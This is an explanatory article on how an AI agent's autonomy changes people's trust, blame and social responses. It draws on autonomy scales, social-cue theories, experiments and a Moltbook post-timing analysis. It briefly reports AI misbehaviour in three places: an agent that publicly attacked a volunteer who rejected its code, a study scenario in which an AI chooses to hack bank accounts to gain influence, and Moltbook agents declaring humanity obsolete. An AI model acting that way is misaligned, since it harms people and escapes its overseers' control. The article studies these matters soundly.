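# How an AI agent's autonomy changes the social signals between it and people

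## Agent autonomy, social cues and how studies vary them

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files, placing orders or writing to people. Some agents need a person's approval for every step, while others run for hours unsupervised. Agents also produce the social signals that people use with one another, such as thanks, apologies, questions and refusals. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction study how an agent's level of supervision changes the way people interpret these signals.

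Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle its deliveries, and a customer receives the message "We are sorry that your parcel came late." In one case, the shop's owner read and approved the draft. In the other, the agent found the delay in the courier's records, then wrote and sent the message without anyone at the shop knowing. From the approved apology, the customer can infer that a person knows about the delay and will probably honor any refund the message offers. The unsupervised apology is evidence only that the shop's system detects late parcels and that somebody once allowed it to write to customers. It doesn't imply that any person regrets the delay. A customer may also read more into it and take the apology as the agent's own, a sign that it noticed the delay, minded and decided to make amends. Since the wording is identical, most customers will have to guess whether a person approved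 the message.

### Degrees of autonomy

Agent autonomy is how far an AI system chooses and carries out actions without a person's direction or approval. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" has no settled meaning. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", whereas Anthropic defines them by whether a language model directs its own process and use of tools. A system that stops to ask before each step fits Anthropic's definition more easily than OpenAI's.

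In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which developers choose to design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They distinguish it from capability, which is how well the agent performs, and from agency, which is its capacity to form an intention and act on it. Having few tools limits an agent's agency. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background therefore has more autonomy but less agency than one that has many tools and keeps asking its user for feedback.

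Their scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. To show that the model and its tools can stay the same at every level, they use one request for all five, which is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | Control the user needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summaries and code while the user plans and leads the research | Planning the work; calling on the agent or approving its actions |
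| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan for the user to edit, then works on its share in parallel | Taking over or handing back work; a shared view of progress |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, asking the user which literature to pursue | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password or a sign-off, for instance on the report's format | Approving consequential actions; setting the conditions for approval |
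| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | An emergency off switch |

Agents at levels 3 and 4 ask different kinds of questions. A level 3 agent may ask the user what the report should achieve, while a level 4 agent has already picked a format and asks the user to approve it. A request for a person's approval before the agent takes an action is called a confirmation request. Feng and colleagues warn that users who only approve may stop reading what they approve.

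An agent's autonomy level alone does not determine how much supervision a particular message received. The shop's agent could be at level 4 in both versions of the story. It sends the apology without the owner's approval unless the owner listed messages to customers among the actions that need it.

The word "operator" has two meanings. At level 1 of the five-level scale, it means a user who is in charge throughout. Outside the scale, it usually means the person who sets up or runs an agent, whether or not they direct its individual acts. In this wider sense, an agent at level 5 also has an operator.

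The scale mostly doesn't distinguish freedom over means from freedom over goals. The agent in the level 5 example has great freedom over means, but its goal still came from the user's request. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) varied both kinds of freedom. In one version of their story, a user tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, which fixes both goal and means. In the next, the user asks only for money, and the system chooses hacking. In the last, the system chooses both the goal and the means, having inferred that money would increase its influence.

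All of this concerns actual autonomy, which can be higher or lower than perceived autonomy, meaning how independent people believe an agent to be. A customer may think an employee was behind a message that nobody approved, or credit an agent with initiative when it only followed a script. Researchers can establish actual autonomy from permissions and activity logs. Feng and colleagues also propose a test in which the agent first attempts a task alone, and a standby user then gives more help each round until the agent reaches a set standard. The least help that suffices determines the agent's autonomy level. Researchers measure perceived autonomy by asking people. Perceived and actual autonomy can differ even when people know how an agent works. In interviews for *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026), people who had built the timers that wake their companion agents still saw the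 agents' choices as independent.

Perceived control, a separate concept, is how far a person feels able to determine what the agent does. Someone can think an agent is highly independent and still feel in control of it, perhaps because an off switch is within reach.

### Social cues in both directions

A social cue is a feature or act that people or agents can read as socially meaningful. People react socially when a machine displays cues such as small talk, gender, age, gestures and facial expressions, according to the abstract of *A Taxonomy of Social Cues for Conversational Agents* (Feine, Gnewuch and colleagues, 2019). The taxonomy has four classes, which *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) still uses: verbal, visual, auditory and invisible. *Software-Based Dialogue Systems* (2021), a survey, gives examples for a similar scheme, with small talk and dialect as verbal cues, movement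 and physical appearance as visual, pitch and laughter as auditory, and response time and touch as invisible.

An agent's social cues depend on its form. A robot or an animated character can look at a person before speaking. An agent that writes emails has its wording, the name in the signature and the time of sending. The timing can reveal whether a person checked the message. For example, if an apology arrives at three in the morning, four seconds after the courier scanned the parcel, a person probably did not read it first. Cues and perceived autonomy are therefore hard to separate, and a study that changes one may unintentionally change the other.

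People also send cues to agents. *Towards Social AI* (2024) surveys systems for reading these cues, with headings on the function of an utterance in a dialogue, the emotion in it, gesture and body language, gaze, and facial expression. An agent that works through text has fewer cues to read. It may receive a thank-you, a curt "fine", an interruption halfway through a task, or nothing.

Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. It is distinct from these cues, which are properties of the agent, such as a name or an apology. A person may see a cue without attributing anything human to the agent.

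### How studies set an agent's autonomy

The simplest way to vary an agent's autonomy is to describe it in a short text, which participants read before answering questions, as in the bank-hacking experiment. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented assistant called Corion. In one version, Corion switches on by itself when a breeze cools the room, drops its calculations and decides to read about wind. In the other, it stays off until somebody turns it on. On a scale from 0 to 100, readers of the first version rated Corion's autonomy at 74.7 on average, and readers of the second rated it at 11.6.

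Written descriptions are cheap, so samples can be large. They also present exactly the same agent to every participant, and can describe agents that nobody could build. But participants are judging an agent they have only imagined, with nothing at stake. They also infer things the text doesn't mention. In a separate experiment, Pauketat and colleagues described Corion as able or unable to sense and feel, without saying how independent it was. Participants rated the Corion that could feel about 37 points higher on autonomy. The effect was much smaller, but remained, when the text also specified how autonomous Corion was. A study that varies an agent's emotions without specifying its autonomy therefore probably changes how autonomous people think it is.

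Researchers can instead have participants interact with a machine that only appears to act by itself. It either follows a script or is controlled by a hidden person, which is known as the Wizard of Oz method. *The Artificial Personality Model* discusses a similar approach, in which chatbots with prewritten replies serve as high-fidelity mock-ups. Participants experience a gaze, pause or apology as it happens, and the researcher can repeat it exactly while telling one group that the machine decides for itself and another that a person controls it. Such a study can isolate perceived autonomy in a live encounter. Researchers learn little about actual autonomy this way, because the machine may have none, and a scripted agent will not make the unplanned mistakes that matter to people who live with an autonomous one.

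Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, has permission settings that give it different amounts of autonomy. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a default setting in which the user is asked to approve every file write and shell command. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action for destructive potential before it runs, and the user sees fewer requests. Another option skips permission checks altogether, which Anthropic advises against outside isolated environments. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's programming interface to examine how much autonomy people grant and how that changes with experience.

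Usage records of this kind show what people do when their own files are at risk, but they are weaker evidence of why people do it. Users choose their own settings, and those who let an agent run unattended may be more skilled than other users or have less to lose. If they also thank the agent more often, the setting may not be the reason. An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning settings at random, but then users are no longer working with settings they chose.

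### When two effects do not add up

A study can test whether an apology like the shop's changes trust differently when the agent acts alone. It can form four groups, one for each combination: with or without an apology, and with the agent acting alone or not. This table gives invented scores for average trust, from 0 to 100, after an agent has made a mistake.

| | No apology | Apology |
|---|---|---|
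| Agent asks before acting | 60 | 70 |
| Agent acts alone | 45 | 40 |

The apology adds 10 points when the agent asks and subtracts 5 when it acts alone. This is an interaction effect, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Its size is the difference between the two differences, (40 − 45) − (70 − 60) = −15. If the last cell held 55 instead of 40, the apology would add 10 points in both rows and acting alone would subtract 15 points in both columns. The interaction would then be zero, and the two separate effects would add up.

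Researchers could not distinguish these situations with two one-factor studies. One study might test the apology only with agents that ask, and find a gain of 10 points. Another might compare asking with acting alone, without apologies, and find a loss of 15. Adding both results to the starting score of 60 predicts 55 for an autonomous agent that apologises, which is 15 points higher than the score in the table. Averaging over the rows gives the apology a benefit of 2.5 points, which is wrong for both agents.

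Interactions are also harder to detect. If each of the four groups has *n* members and individual scores vary with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average apology effect is σ/√*n*, while that of the interaction is 2σ/√*n*. Estimating the interaction equally precisely takes four times as many people, so a null result from a small study is poor evidence that two effects simply add up. Pauketat and colleagues ran into this problem when they crossed autonomy with the capacity to feel. With 741 participants, they found no significant interaction in how much mind people saw in Corion (p = 0.114). With 1,451, they found a very small but significant one (p = 0.031). They had also removed the labels "autonomy" and "sentience" from the texts, so sample size may not be the whole explanation.

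Autonomy can change the size of another factor's effect without reversing its direction. In the experiment in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), users had the least trust in agents that personalised their help without regard to users' privacy preferences, at every level of autonomy. The loss of trust was smaller when the agent's autonomy depended on the risk involved.

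### Trust, social presence and blame

Most of these studies measure trust with a questionnaire. *The Artificial Social Agent Questionnaire (ASAQ)* (Fitrianie, Bruijnes and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as a user's belief in an agent's reliability, truthfulness and ability. Respondents rate statements such as "I can rely on [the agent]" from −3 (disagree) to +3 (agree), and a reworded version lets onlookers rate someone else's interaction with the agent. Separate statements, such as "[The agent] is a social entity", measure social presence, the feeling of being with another social being rather than a device.

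An agent can score higher than another on trust but lower on social presence. When people watched videos of various agents in use, Apple's voice assistant Siri averaged 1.17 on trust and −0.99 on social presence, while Paro, a therapeutic robot shaped like a baby seal, averaged −0.04 and 0.23. Comparisons across studies are harder because researchers have rarely used the same questionnaires. In an earlier survey of conference papers, Fitrianie and colleagues counted 89 questionnaires in 81 studies, and 76% of them appeared in only one paper.

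Blame is a judgment that someone or something is at fault for a harm. Carro and Lagnado had participants rate each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how much it was to blame, how far it had caused the harm and how far it could have foreseen it. Because the scores are not shares of a fixed total, blame for an agent can rise without falling for its user. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain an action and answer for its consequences. People can blame software, but doing so does not make anyone accountable for what it did.

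A trust rating records what a user believes about an agent, whereas reliance means acting on what the agent produces or letting it proceed unchecked. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) notes that an agent often cannot observe its user's trust directly, and proposes using the depth of the user's interventions as a behavioural proxy. This proxy can misrepresent trust. An engineer who trusts an agent may still inspect every change because company rules require it, and one who distrusts it may approve changes without checking them when busy.

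## Whether people think a human or a machine is behind a social signal

A customer who reads the shop's apology cannot see whether the owner approved it, and may not know that the shop uses an agent. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how much it matters whether people think a human or a machine is behind such a message. People are often polite to machines, but researchers disagree about whether a machine's signals are enough to produce reactions like this or whether people must also believe that a person is behind them. Three accounts have shaped the debate, and they have different implications for agents that act with less supervision.

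### Three accounts of social responses to machines

Clifford Nass and colleagues argue that people respond to social cues automatically. As *Does Humanity Matter?* (Appel, von der Pütten and colleagues, 2012) explains, their reasoning is that the human brain evolved when only humans used language, so people had no need to check whether a speaker was human. Speech, interactivity or a familiar social role therefore still triggers the habits people have with one another, even when they know they are using a computer. Nass and colleagues supported this by repeating experiments from social psychology with a computer in place of one of the people. Participants were polite to the computers, applied gender stereotypes to male and female voices, and felt team spirit towards a computer on their own team. Other researchers later found the same politeness towards a virtual character named MAX, which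 participants rated more favourably when it asked for their opinion itself than when they filled in a paper questionnaire.

If Nass is right, an agent's autonomy has no effect of its own. The approved apology and the unsupervised one have the same wording, so customers should react to them the same way. Autonomy could still matter indirectly by adding cues, since an agent allowed to write to customers unprompted will probably send more messages and answer faster.

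Jim Blascovich and colleagues gave belief a larger role in their threshold model of social influence. They distinguish an avatar, a digital figure whose behaviour reflects that of a particular person, from an agent, whose behaviour comes from an algorithm. In their model, people always respond socially to a figure they think is an avatar, but respond to one they think is an agent only if it behaves realistically enough. The effect of belief also depends on the kind of response. Appel and colleagues give the example of a virtual character that fires a loud gun, which frightens people whoever controls it. But praise after a shared task might influence people more if they think it comes from a person.

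On the threshold model, a customer who thinks the owner approved the apology should respond to it even if it is clumsy, while one who thinks the agent acted alone should respond only if the message is convincing. More autonomy would then weaken the influence of crude agents but not realistic ones. The model is hard to refute with a single null result, because an agent that influences people as much as a human does may have passed the threshold.

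Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer proposed a third account in *Social Robots as Depictions of Social Agents* (2023). They compare a social robot to a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. People can see it as machinery, as a depiction and as the character it depicts, and can switch between these views. Someone who returns a robot's greeting is playing along with the character and need not believe that the machinery is greeting them. People also understand that somebody made the depiction and is responsible for what it does.

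Clark and Fischer's account suggests that people will keep thanking and greeting an agent however autonomous it becomes, and will still look to its makers or owners when something goes wrong. The shop's customer might accept the apology from the character and expect the refund from the shop. But the comparison with puppets fits a highly autonomous agent less well, because a puppeteer chooses the puppet's lines, while the shop's owner only set up the agent that wrote the apology.

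### Beliefs and cues in one experiment

By 2012 there was evidence for both Nass's and Blascovich's views, and Appel and colleagues review much of it. In one experiment, participants did worse at an unfamiliar task when two avatars watched them, but not when two agents did. In another, people who believed a human was interviewing them through a computer smiled more and filled more silences than people who believed the interviewer was an artificial intelligence, but the two groups rated the interviewer similarly. In a third, this belief had no effect on social presence, but a more human-like picture increased it. In a study of humour by Nass's own group, people responded socially to a computer, but more strongly when they thought they were chatting with a person.

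An earlier study by von der Pütten and colleagues found that a virtual character's nods affected people more than their beliefs about who controlled it. However, every participant saw a human-like figure, so even those who saw no nods had plenty of social cues. Appel and colleagues therefore chose a wider contrast. They randomly assigned participants to four groups, which differed in whether the partner appeared as a virtual woman or a text window and whether participants were led to believe it was a human or a computer. In every group, the partner asked three increasingly personal questions, which the participant answered aloud.

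The virtual woman had a voice, blinked, breathed, and nodded or shifted posture in response to the participant's speech and head movements. The experimenters told half the participants who saw her that she copied the movements of another participant next door, who was watching them on live video. They told the other half that an artificial intelligence program was talking to them. The two text groups heard similar stories. An experimenter in the next room actually triggered all the questions by hand in all four groups, so only the participants' beliefs about control varied.

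Cues affected more outcomes than belief did. Participants who spoke with the virtual woman reported a stronger sense of mutual awareness, attributed more positive characteristics to their partner and gave it more attention than those who used text. Believing that the partner was human increased only social presence. These results mostly support Nass's account, although it does not predict that belief would affect social presence.

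The text groups also saw different interfaces. To make the human partner credible, Appel and colleagues added a send button, a delay of 15 to 30 seconds before each question and a notice that the other participant was typing. The supposed computer had a plain window. The delay and the typing notice are social cues, so they could explain part of any difference between the text groups. This problem does not affect the groups that saw the virtual woman. The experiment cannot test Clark and Fischer's account, because nobody asked the participants who was answerable for what their partner said.

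### Following a gaze and answering an interviewer

Questionnaires record what people notice about their own reactions. Psychologists can also measure a faster response with a gaze-cueing task. *Pre-exposure to Ambiguous Faces Modulates Top-Down Control of Attentional Orienting* describes the task. A face on a screen looks straight ahead and then to one side. A target appears on that side or the other, and the participant reacts to it as quickly as possible. People usually react faster when the target is where the face is looking. The gaze-cueing effect is the average reaction time on the opposite side minus the average on the side of the gaze. Researchers long considered the effect a reflex, partly because infants show it at three months.

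In *I See What You Mean*, Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012) showed participants pictures of a human face and a robot face. They told some participants that they were looking at a human or a robot, and others that the human face belonged to a mannequin or that a person controlled the robot's eyes. The gaze-cueing effect was significantly larger when participants believed that the behaviour was human. According to *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, the robot's gaze had as large an effect as the human's when participants thought a person controlled it, and the human face had no more effect than the robot's when they thought it was a mannequin. In a follow-up study, the belief also affected an early response in brain recordings, between 100 and 140 milliseconds.

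These results are hard to reconcile with either Nass's account or Blascovich's. Nass's account doesn't allow for belief to have an effect when the pictures are the same. Blascovich's threshold model does, but mainly on deliberate responses, and following a gaze is closer to an automatic one, like being startled by a gunshot. Still, participants also followed the gaze of a plain robot, and *Can the robot “see” what I see?* notes that even an arrow can shift attention. Belief seems to strengthen a response that the cue can produce on its own.

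Appearance can matter more in other tasks. In *Humans vs. Robots*, Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026) tracked participants' eyes as different hands pointed to where something would happen. Participants used pointing by a human hand and a humanoid robot hand, but not by a three-fingered gripper, although all three pointed in the same directions and were equally reliable. The study tested the effect of appearance, so it doesn't show whether participants would have followed the gripper if they had thought a person was steering it.

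Believing that a person is present can also make people more guarded. Lucas, Gratch and colleagues tested this in *It's Only a Computer* (2014), with a virtual interviewer that asked health-screening questions. They told some participants that the interviewer was automated and others that a human operated it. Those who believed it was automated said they were less afraid to disclose things about themselves and tried less to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose. Nass's account again predicts no difference. The threshold model fits better, since a listener with less social influence should be less intimidating. People may therefore tell an agent things they would keep from a human, if it seems to have no person behind it.

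### Responses to agents and humans across many studies

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 468 results from 146 studies published between 2003 and 2024. In each study, some people dealt with a partner they believed to be an agent and others with one they believed to be human. The two partners had the same role and performed equally well. Zhou and colleagues measure each difference with Hedges' *g*, the gap between the two group averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. Negative values mean people gave agents less than they gave humans.

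| Response | Studies | Difference (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing agency to the partner | 11 | −0.71 | −1.16 to −0.25 |
| Behaving prosocially, for instance by sharing money | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
| Attributing responsibility to the partner | 12 | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilt | 8 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |
| Social presence | 9 | −0.28 | −0.52 to −0.05 |
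| Trust as people report it | 25 | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Trust as people act on it | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Self-disclosure | 9 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.21 |

People relied on agents about as much as on humans but were less generous to agents. Nass's prediction of equal treatment thus holds for some responses and fails for others. An earlier meta-analysis concluded that avatars have more social influence than agents, but it pooled all kinds of response, so its result doesn't show this difference. Agents' lower scores on responsibility are compatible with Clark and Fischer's account, but confirming it would take evidence that people assign the missing responsibility to the agent's makers or owners.

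Some of the null results are better supported than others. Zhou and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are with and without a difference. The data on trusting behavior were about 13 times as likely if there was no difference. For reported trust, the ratio was less than 3, so people may trust agents slightly less than humans. For self-disclosure, it was about 11, so the greater openness that Lucas and colleagues found may be specific to situations where people fear being judged, such as health interviews.

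People attributed much less responsibility to agents than to humans when they only imagined the interaction (*g* = −0.63). In live interactions, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant (−0.19). Only three studies were live, and all three took place in laboratories while the imagined ones ran online, so the cause of this difference is uncertain. People found agents less likeable than humans when the two looked different (−0.54), but about equally likeable when their appearance matched (−0.06). Some apparent prejudice against machines may therefore be a reaction to appearance.

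Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, and none of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria. The averages therefore describe how people treated older chatbots, robots and virtual characters, usually in a single session.

These studies also provide little evidence about autonomy, which is a matter of degree and separate from whether a signal comes from a human or a computer. An agent that asks before every step and one that runs alone all night are both computers, while a call-centre worker who must read from a script is human but has little freedom. When Appel and colleagues told participants that they were talking to an artificial intelligence program, they did not mention whether anyone supervised it.

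The meta-analysis likewise puts very different machines into one category. Some ran on their own algorithms, hidden people controlled others, and some existed only in written descriptions. Zhou and colleagues could compare the first two types on qualities such as rapport and empathy. Relative to human partners, machines with hidden controllers scored 0.12 and machines that ran by themselves scored 0.02, and neither differed significantly from zero. How the machine really worked seems to have mattered little to people who had the same belief about it. Measuring the effect of autonomy requires experiments in which the source is always a machine but its independence varies. Some later experiments do this while also varying the machine's appearance.

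### Moltbook and the timing of posts

When an agent is built on a language model, there may be no simple answer to whether a person or a machine is behind its posts. A person may write the agent's character, choose how often it wakes and sometimes tell it what to post, while the model composes every sentence. This became a public issue in late January 2026, when Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened. Within days, its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. By October, *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) had analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

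Many observers took the early posts to be the agents' own ideas. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts findings that made this doubtful. The security company Wiz found that anyone could access the site's database, which showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. The news outlet 404 Media found that people could use the same flaw to post as any agent. A declaration of consciousness might therefore come from an agent acting alone, an agent following a request, or a person posting directly.

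Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that works continuously on a user's computer and connects a language model to messaging services and tools. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes its scheduler, called the heartbeat, which wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to work through a checklist. If the user has installed Moltbook's instructions, the agent fetches the site's current checklist, reads the feed and may write something.

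Li used the heartbeat to look for human influence. An agent that posts on its schedule should leave fairly even gaps between posts, but the gaps will be less regular if a person tells it to post at odd times. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of an agent's gaps divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean allows an agent that posts every hour to be compared with one that posts every six.

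Suppose one agent's gaps between posts are 3.9, 4.0, 4.0 and 4.1 hours. The mean is 4.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the coefficient of variation is about 0.02. Another agent's gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 11 hours. The mean is 3.0 and the standard deviation is about 4.6, so the coefficient is about 1.5. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and the rest as mixed. The calculation uses only posts, because agents may comment at any time in reaction to others.

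Li collected 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Only 9,838 of the agents, fewer than one in five, had posted at least five times. Li classed 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as mixed. The agents classed as human-influenced were a majority of this more active group but about 10% of all agents that posted.

Li also traced six themes that had made headlines to the first account that posted about each. The first accounts to post about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency had irregular timing. The first to post against humanity had mixed timing, with a coefficient of 0.88, and the other two could not be classified. None of the six had clearly regular timing, which gives some reason to doubt that the most famous posts were spontaneous.

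Li had no set of posts of known origin, so the main check on the method relied on a shutdown. Moltbook went offline after the security breach and cancelled every agent's login. Li reasoned that if irregular timing reflects an attentive human, agents with irregular timing should return first. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

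This is weak support. Every agent needed its operator to log it in again, so an early return shows that the operator was paying attention, not that the operator wrote or requested the posts. Li also gives conflicting accounts of the order of return. Elsewhere in the paper, the share of autonomous agents reaches 47.9% in the days after the restart, and Li's explanation is that they resumed before human operators did. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are almost 68 hours apart.

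A second check failed to support the method. Li looked for promotional language, signs that an agent was completing a task, and forced statements about being an AI, and found no significant association between these and timing (p = 0.20). Li concludes that timing and content capture different kinds of human influence. But the result would be the same if timing revealed little about human influence.

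### What timing cannot reveal

An agent can post irregularly without any human involvement. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) replies to Li that mentions by other agents, request limits, a closed laptop or an exhausted budget can all disrupt the timing of an agent's posts. An agent may also wake on time and decide not to post.

An agent with more freedom to decide when it has something to say can look less autonomous on Li's measure. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *p*, independently each time. The average gap between posts is 4/*p* hours and the standard deviation is 4√(1 − *p*)/*p*, so the coefficient of variation is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts every time scores 0, while one that posts half the time scores about 0.71 in the long run and is classed as mixed. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three wakings out of four.

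Agents that react to events are even more likely to be misclassified as human-influenced. If the events arrive at random and the agent posts in response to each, the coefficient approaches 1, the boundary of Li's human-influenced category. When such agents have made only a handful of posts, chance alone will put some of them over that boundary.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found many irregular agents that were almost certainly automated. Of the 100 most active agents still present near the end of their 40-day study, 99 had irregular timing, with typical gaps of less than four minutes. They acted in rapid bursts and then fell silent. The busiest produced 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Irregular timing is therefore poor evidence that a human is behind an agent's activity. The analysis does not show how many of Li's agents were in the wrong category, because it includes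 comments, which Li left out.

Very short gaps between comments can be better evidence of automation than evenly spaced ones. Lewis examined an agent called eudaemon_0 that wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days. Two of them, each more than 700 characters long, appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart. Nobody could have typed them that fast, but a person could still have told the agent which subjects to raise.

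Regular timing doesn't rule out human influence, because a person can shape what an agent writes long before it posts. OpenClaw stores the agent's character in a text file called SOUL.md and loads it each time the agent wakes. The user can edit it, and so can the agent if it has permission. Lewis describes AI-Noon, an assistant to a Muslim household in Singapore, whose setup included prayer reminders and Sufi traditions. On Moltbook, AI-Noon compared checking information to verifying the chain of narrators behind a saying of the Prophet Muhammad, and other agents adopted the idea. AI-Noon may have made the comparison unprompted, but the household's setup made it much more likely.

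Agents that wake on a regular schedule may still have little choice about what they do. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook, waking them every 20 minutes for a week. Each time, the agents had to follow, in order, the same seven steps that the researchers had written. The researchers also restarted some sessions by hand after technical failures, which would make the timing less regular without giving a person more influence over the wording.

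Timing is at best evidence of who started a particular post, not of who chose the agent's character, suggested the post's subject or approved its words. If a shop's owner approved a week of apologies on Monday and scheduled them for exactly nine each morning, the sender would look autonomous on Li's measure, although a person had read every message. Similar doubts about a person's role arose when an agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code for the programming library matplotlib.

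## Human-like cues combined with high or low autonomy

An agent can seem more or less human and act more or less on its own, even when people know it is a machine. The shop could sign its agent's apologies "Emma" or "Order system", and could let the agent send them alone or have the owner approve each one. If the name "Emma" raises customers' trust, autonomy could strengthen that effect, perhaps because a name suits something that makes its own decisions. Autonomy could also leave the effect unchanged or weaken it, for instance if customers find an unsupervised machine with a woman's name unsettling.

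Human-like cues usually raise trust when researchers vary only those cues. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) cites studies of names, faces and conversational styles, and a meta-analysis of human–robot interaction that found a positive effect for many kinds of agent. Far fewer experiments also vary autonomy. The main ones date from 2014 to 2018, before agents built on language models, and used simulated cars, simple chatbots and a remote-controlled robot.

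### Appearance and autonomy in simulated cars

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2015) put 89 participants through three unmanned driving scenarios with an artificial driving agent that looked either human-like or like a gadget and had either high or low autonomy. Participants saw the agent more positively when it looked human-like, and also when it had high autonomy.

Lee and colleagues proposed that high autonomy acts as a social cue, much like a human-like face or voice. In their model, a human-like appearance and high autonomy each lead people to anthropomorphise the agent more. This gives them a stronger feeling of social presence, which in turn makes the agent seem more intelligent, safer and more trustworthy. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another, supported this model.

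The simplest version of the path predicts no interaction. Let *H* be 1 for a human-like agent and 0 for a gadget-like one, and let *A* be 1 for high autonomy and 0 for low. Suppose that each factor adds a fixed amount to social presence *S*, and that trust *T* rises in proportion to social presence:

*S* = *s* + *hH* + *aA*

*T* = *t* + *bS*

A human-like appearance then raises trust by *bh*, whatever the agent's autonomy. For this effect to depend on autonomy, the first equation would need an extra term *kHA*, meaning that a human-like appearance creates more social presence in an autonomous agent (or less, if *k* is negative). Otherwise the second equation would have to be a curve, for instance because trust stops rising once social presence is strong.

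The abstract by Lee and colleagues reports two separate effects and mentions no interaction, which is consistent with the effects simply adding together. But with about 22 people in each of the four groups, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.42 standard deviations (2σ/√*n*). An estimated interaction would have to exceed roughly 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

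The evidence for the last step of the path is also weaker than for the first, because Lee and colleagues assigned appearance and autonomy to participants but could only measure social presence. People who already trusted the agent may have felt more at ease with it and so reported more social presence.

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) randomly assigned 100 people in a driving simulator to one of three cars. The first was an ordinary car that the participant drove. The second could control its own steering and speed. The third had the same self-driving features, but the experimenters also called it Iris, referred to it as female and gave it a recorded human voice. In the second car, an experimenter explained the features and announced what was about to happen, using nearly the same script as Iris. The main difference between the second and third groups was therefore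 whether the information seemed to come from the car.

Participants filled in a questionnaire after a first course. On the second course, another car pulled out, and all but one participant crashed. Waytz and colleagues reasoned that people who trust their car stay calmer, so they measured heart rates and had observers rate from video how startled each person looked.

| Average score | Ordinary car | Self-driving car | Self-driving car called Iris |
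|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like mental capacities (0 to 10) | 2.63 | 5.86 | 7.30 |
| Trust as people reported it | −0.60 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Trust inferred from heart rate and startle | −0.23 | −0.35 | 0.39 |
| Overall trust | −0.52 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Blame for the vehicle and its makers | −0.60 | 0.47 | 0.11 |

All rows except the first use standardised scores, on which zero is the average across participants.

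Autonomy and human-like cues affected different measures of trust. People reported more trust in the plain self-driving car than in the ordinary one, but they were no calmer when it crashed. Iris's name and voice made people calmer (p = 0.001), but did not significantly increase the trust they reported in a self-driving car (p = 0.14). Waytz and colleagues write that Iris's drivers reported more trust, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers' Trust* repeats this. Iris's drivers did report more trust than drivers of the ordinary car, but between the two self-driving cars, only the overall score and the physical reactions differed significantly.

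To test for an interaction, Waytz and colleagues would have needed a fourth car that was human-like but not autonomous. Participants could have steered it themselves while Iris talked them through the course. Iris raised overall trust in the self-driving car from 0.09 to 0.41, a gain of 0.32, but her effect in an ordinary car is unknown. If she had raised trust in the ordinary car by the same amount, from −0.52 to −0.20, the effects of autonomy and human-like cues would add up. A smaller increase would mean that autonomy strengthens the effect of the cues, and a larger one would mean that autonomy weakens it. Data from the other three cars can't distinguish between these possibilities, however many people drive them.

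In their mediation analysis, Waytz and colleagues coded the three cars as 0, 1 and 2, which treats autonomy and the human-like cues as equal steps on a single scale. Perceived human-like capacities statistically accounted for the rise in trust along this scale, but the analysis doesn't show how much of the rise came from autonomy and how much from the cues.

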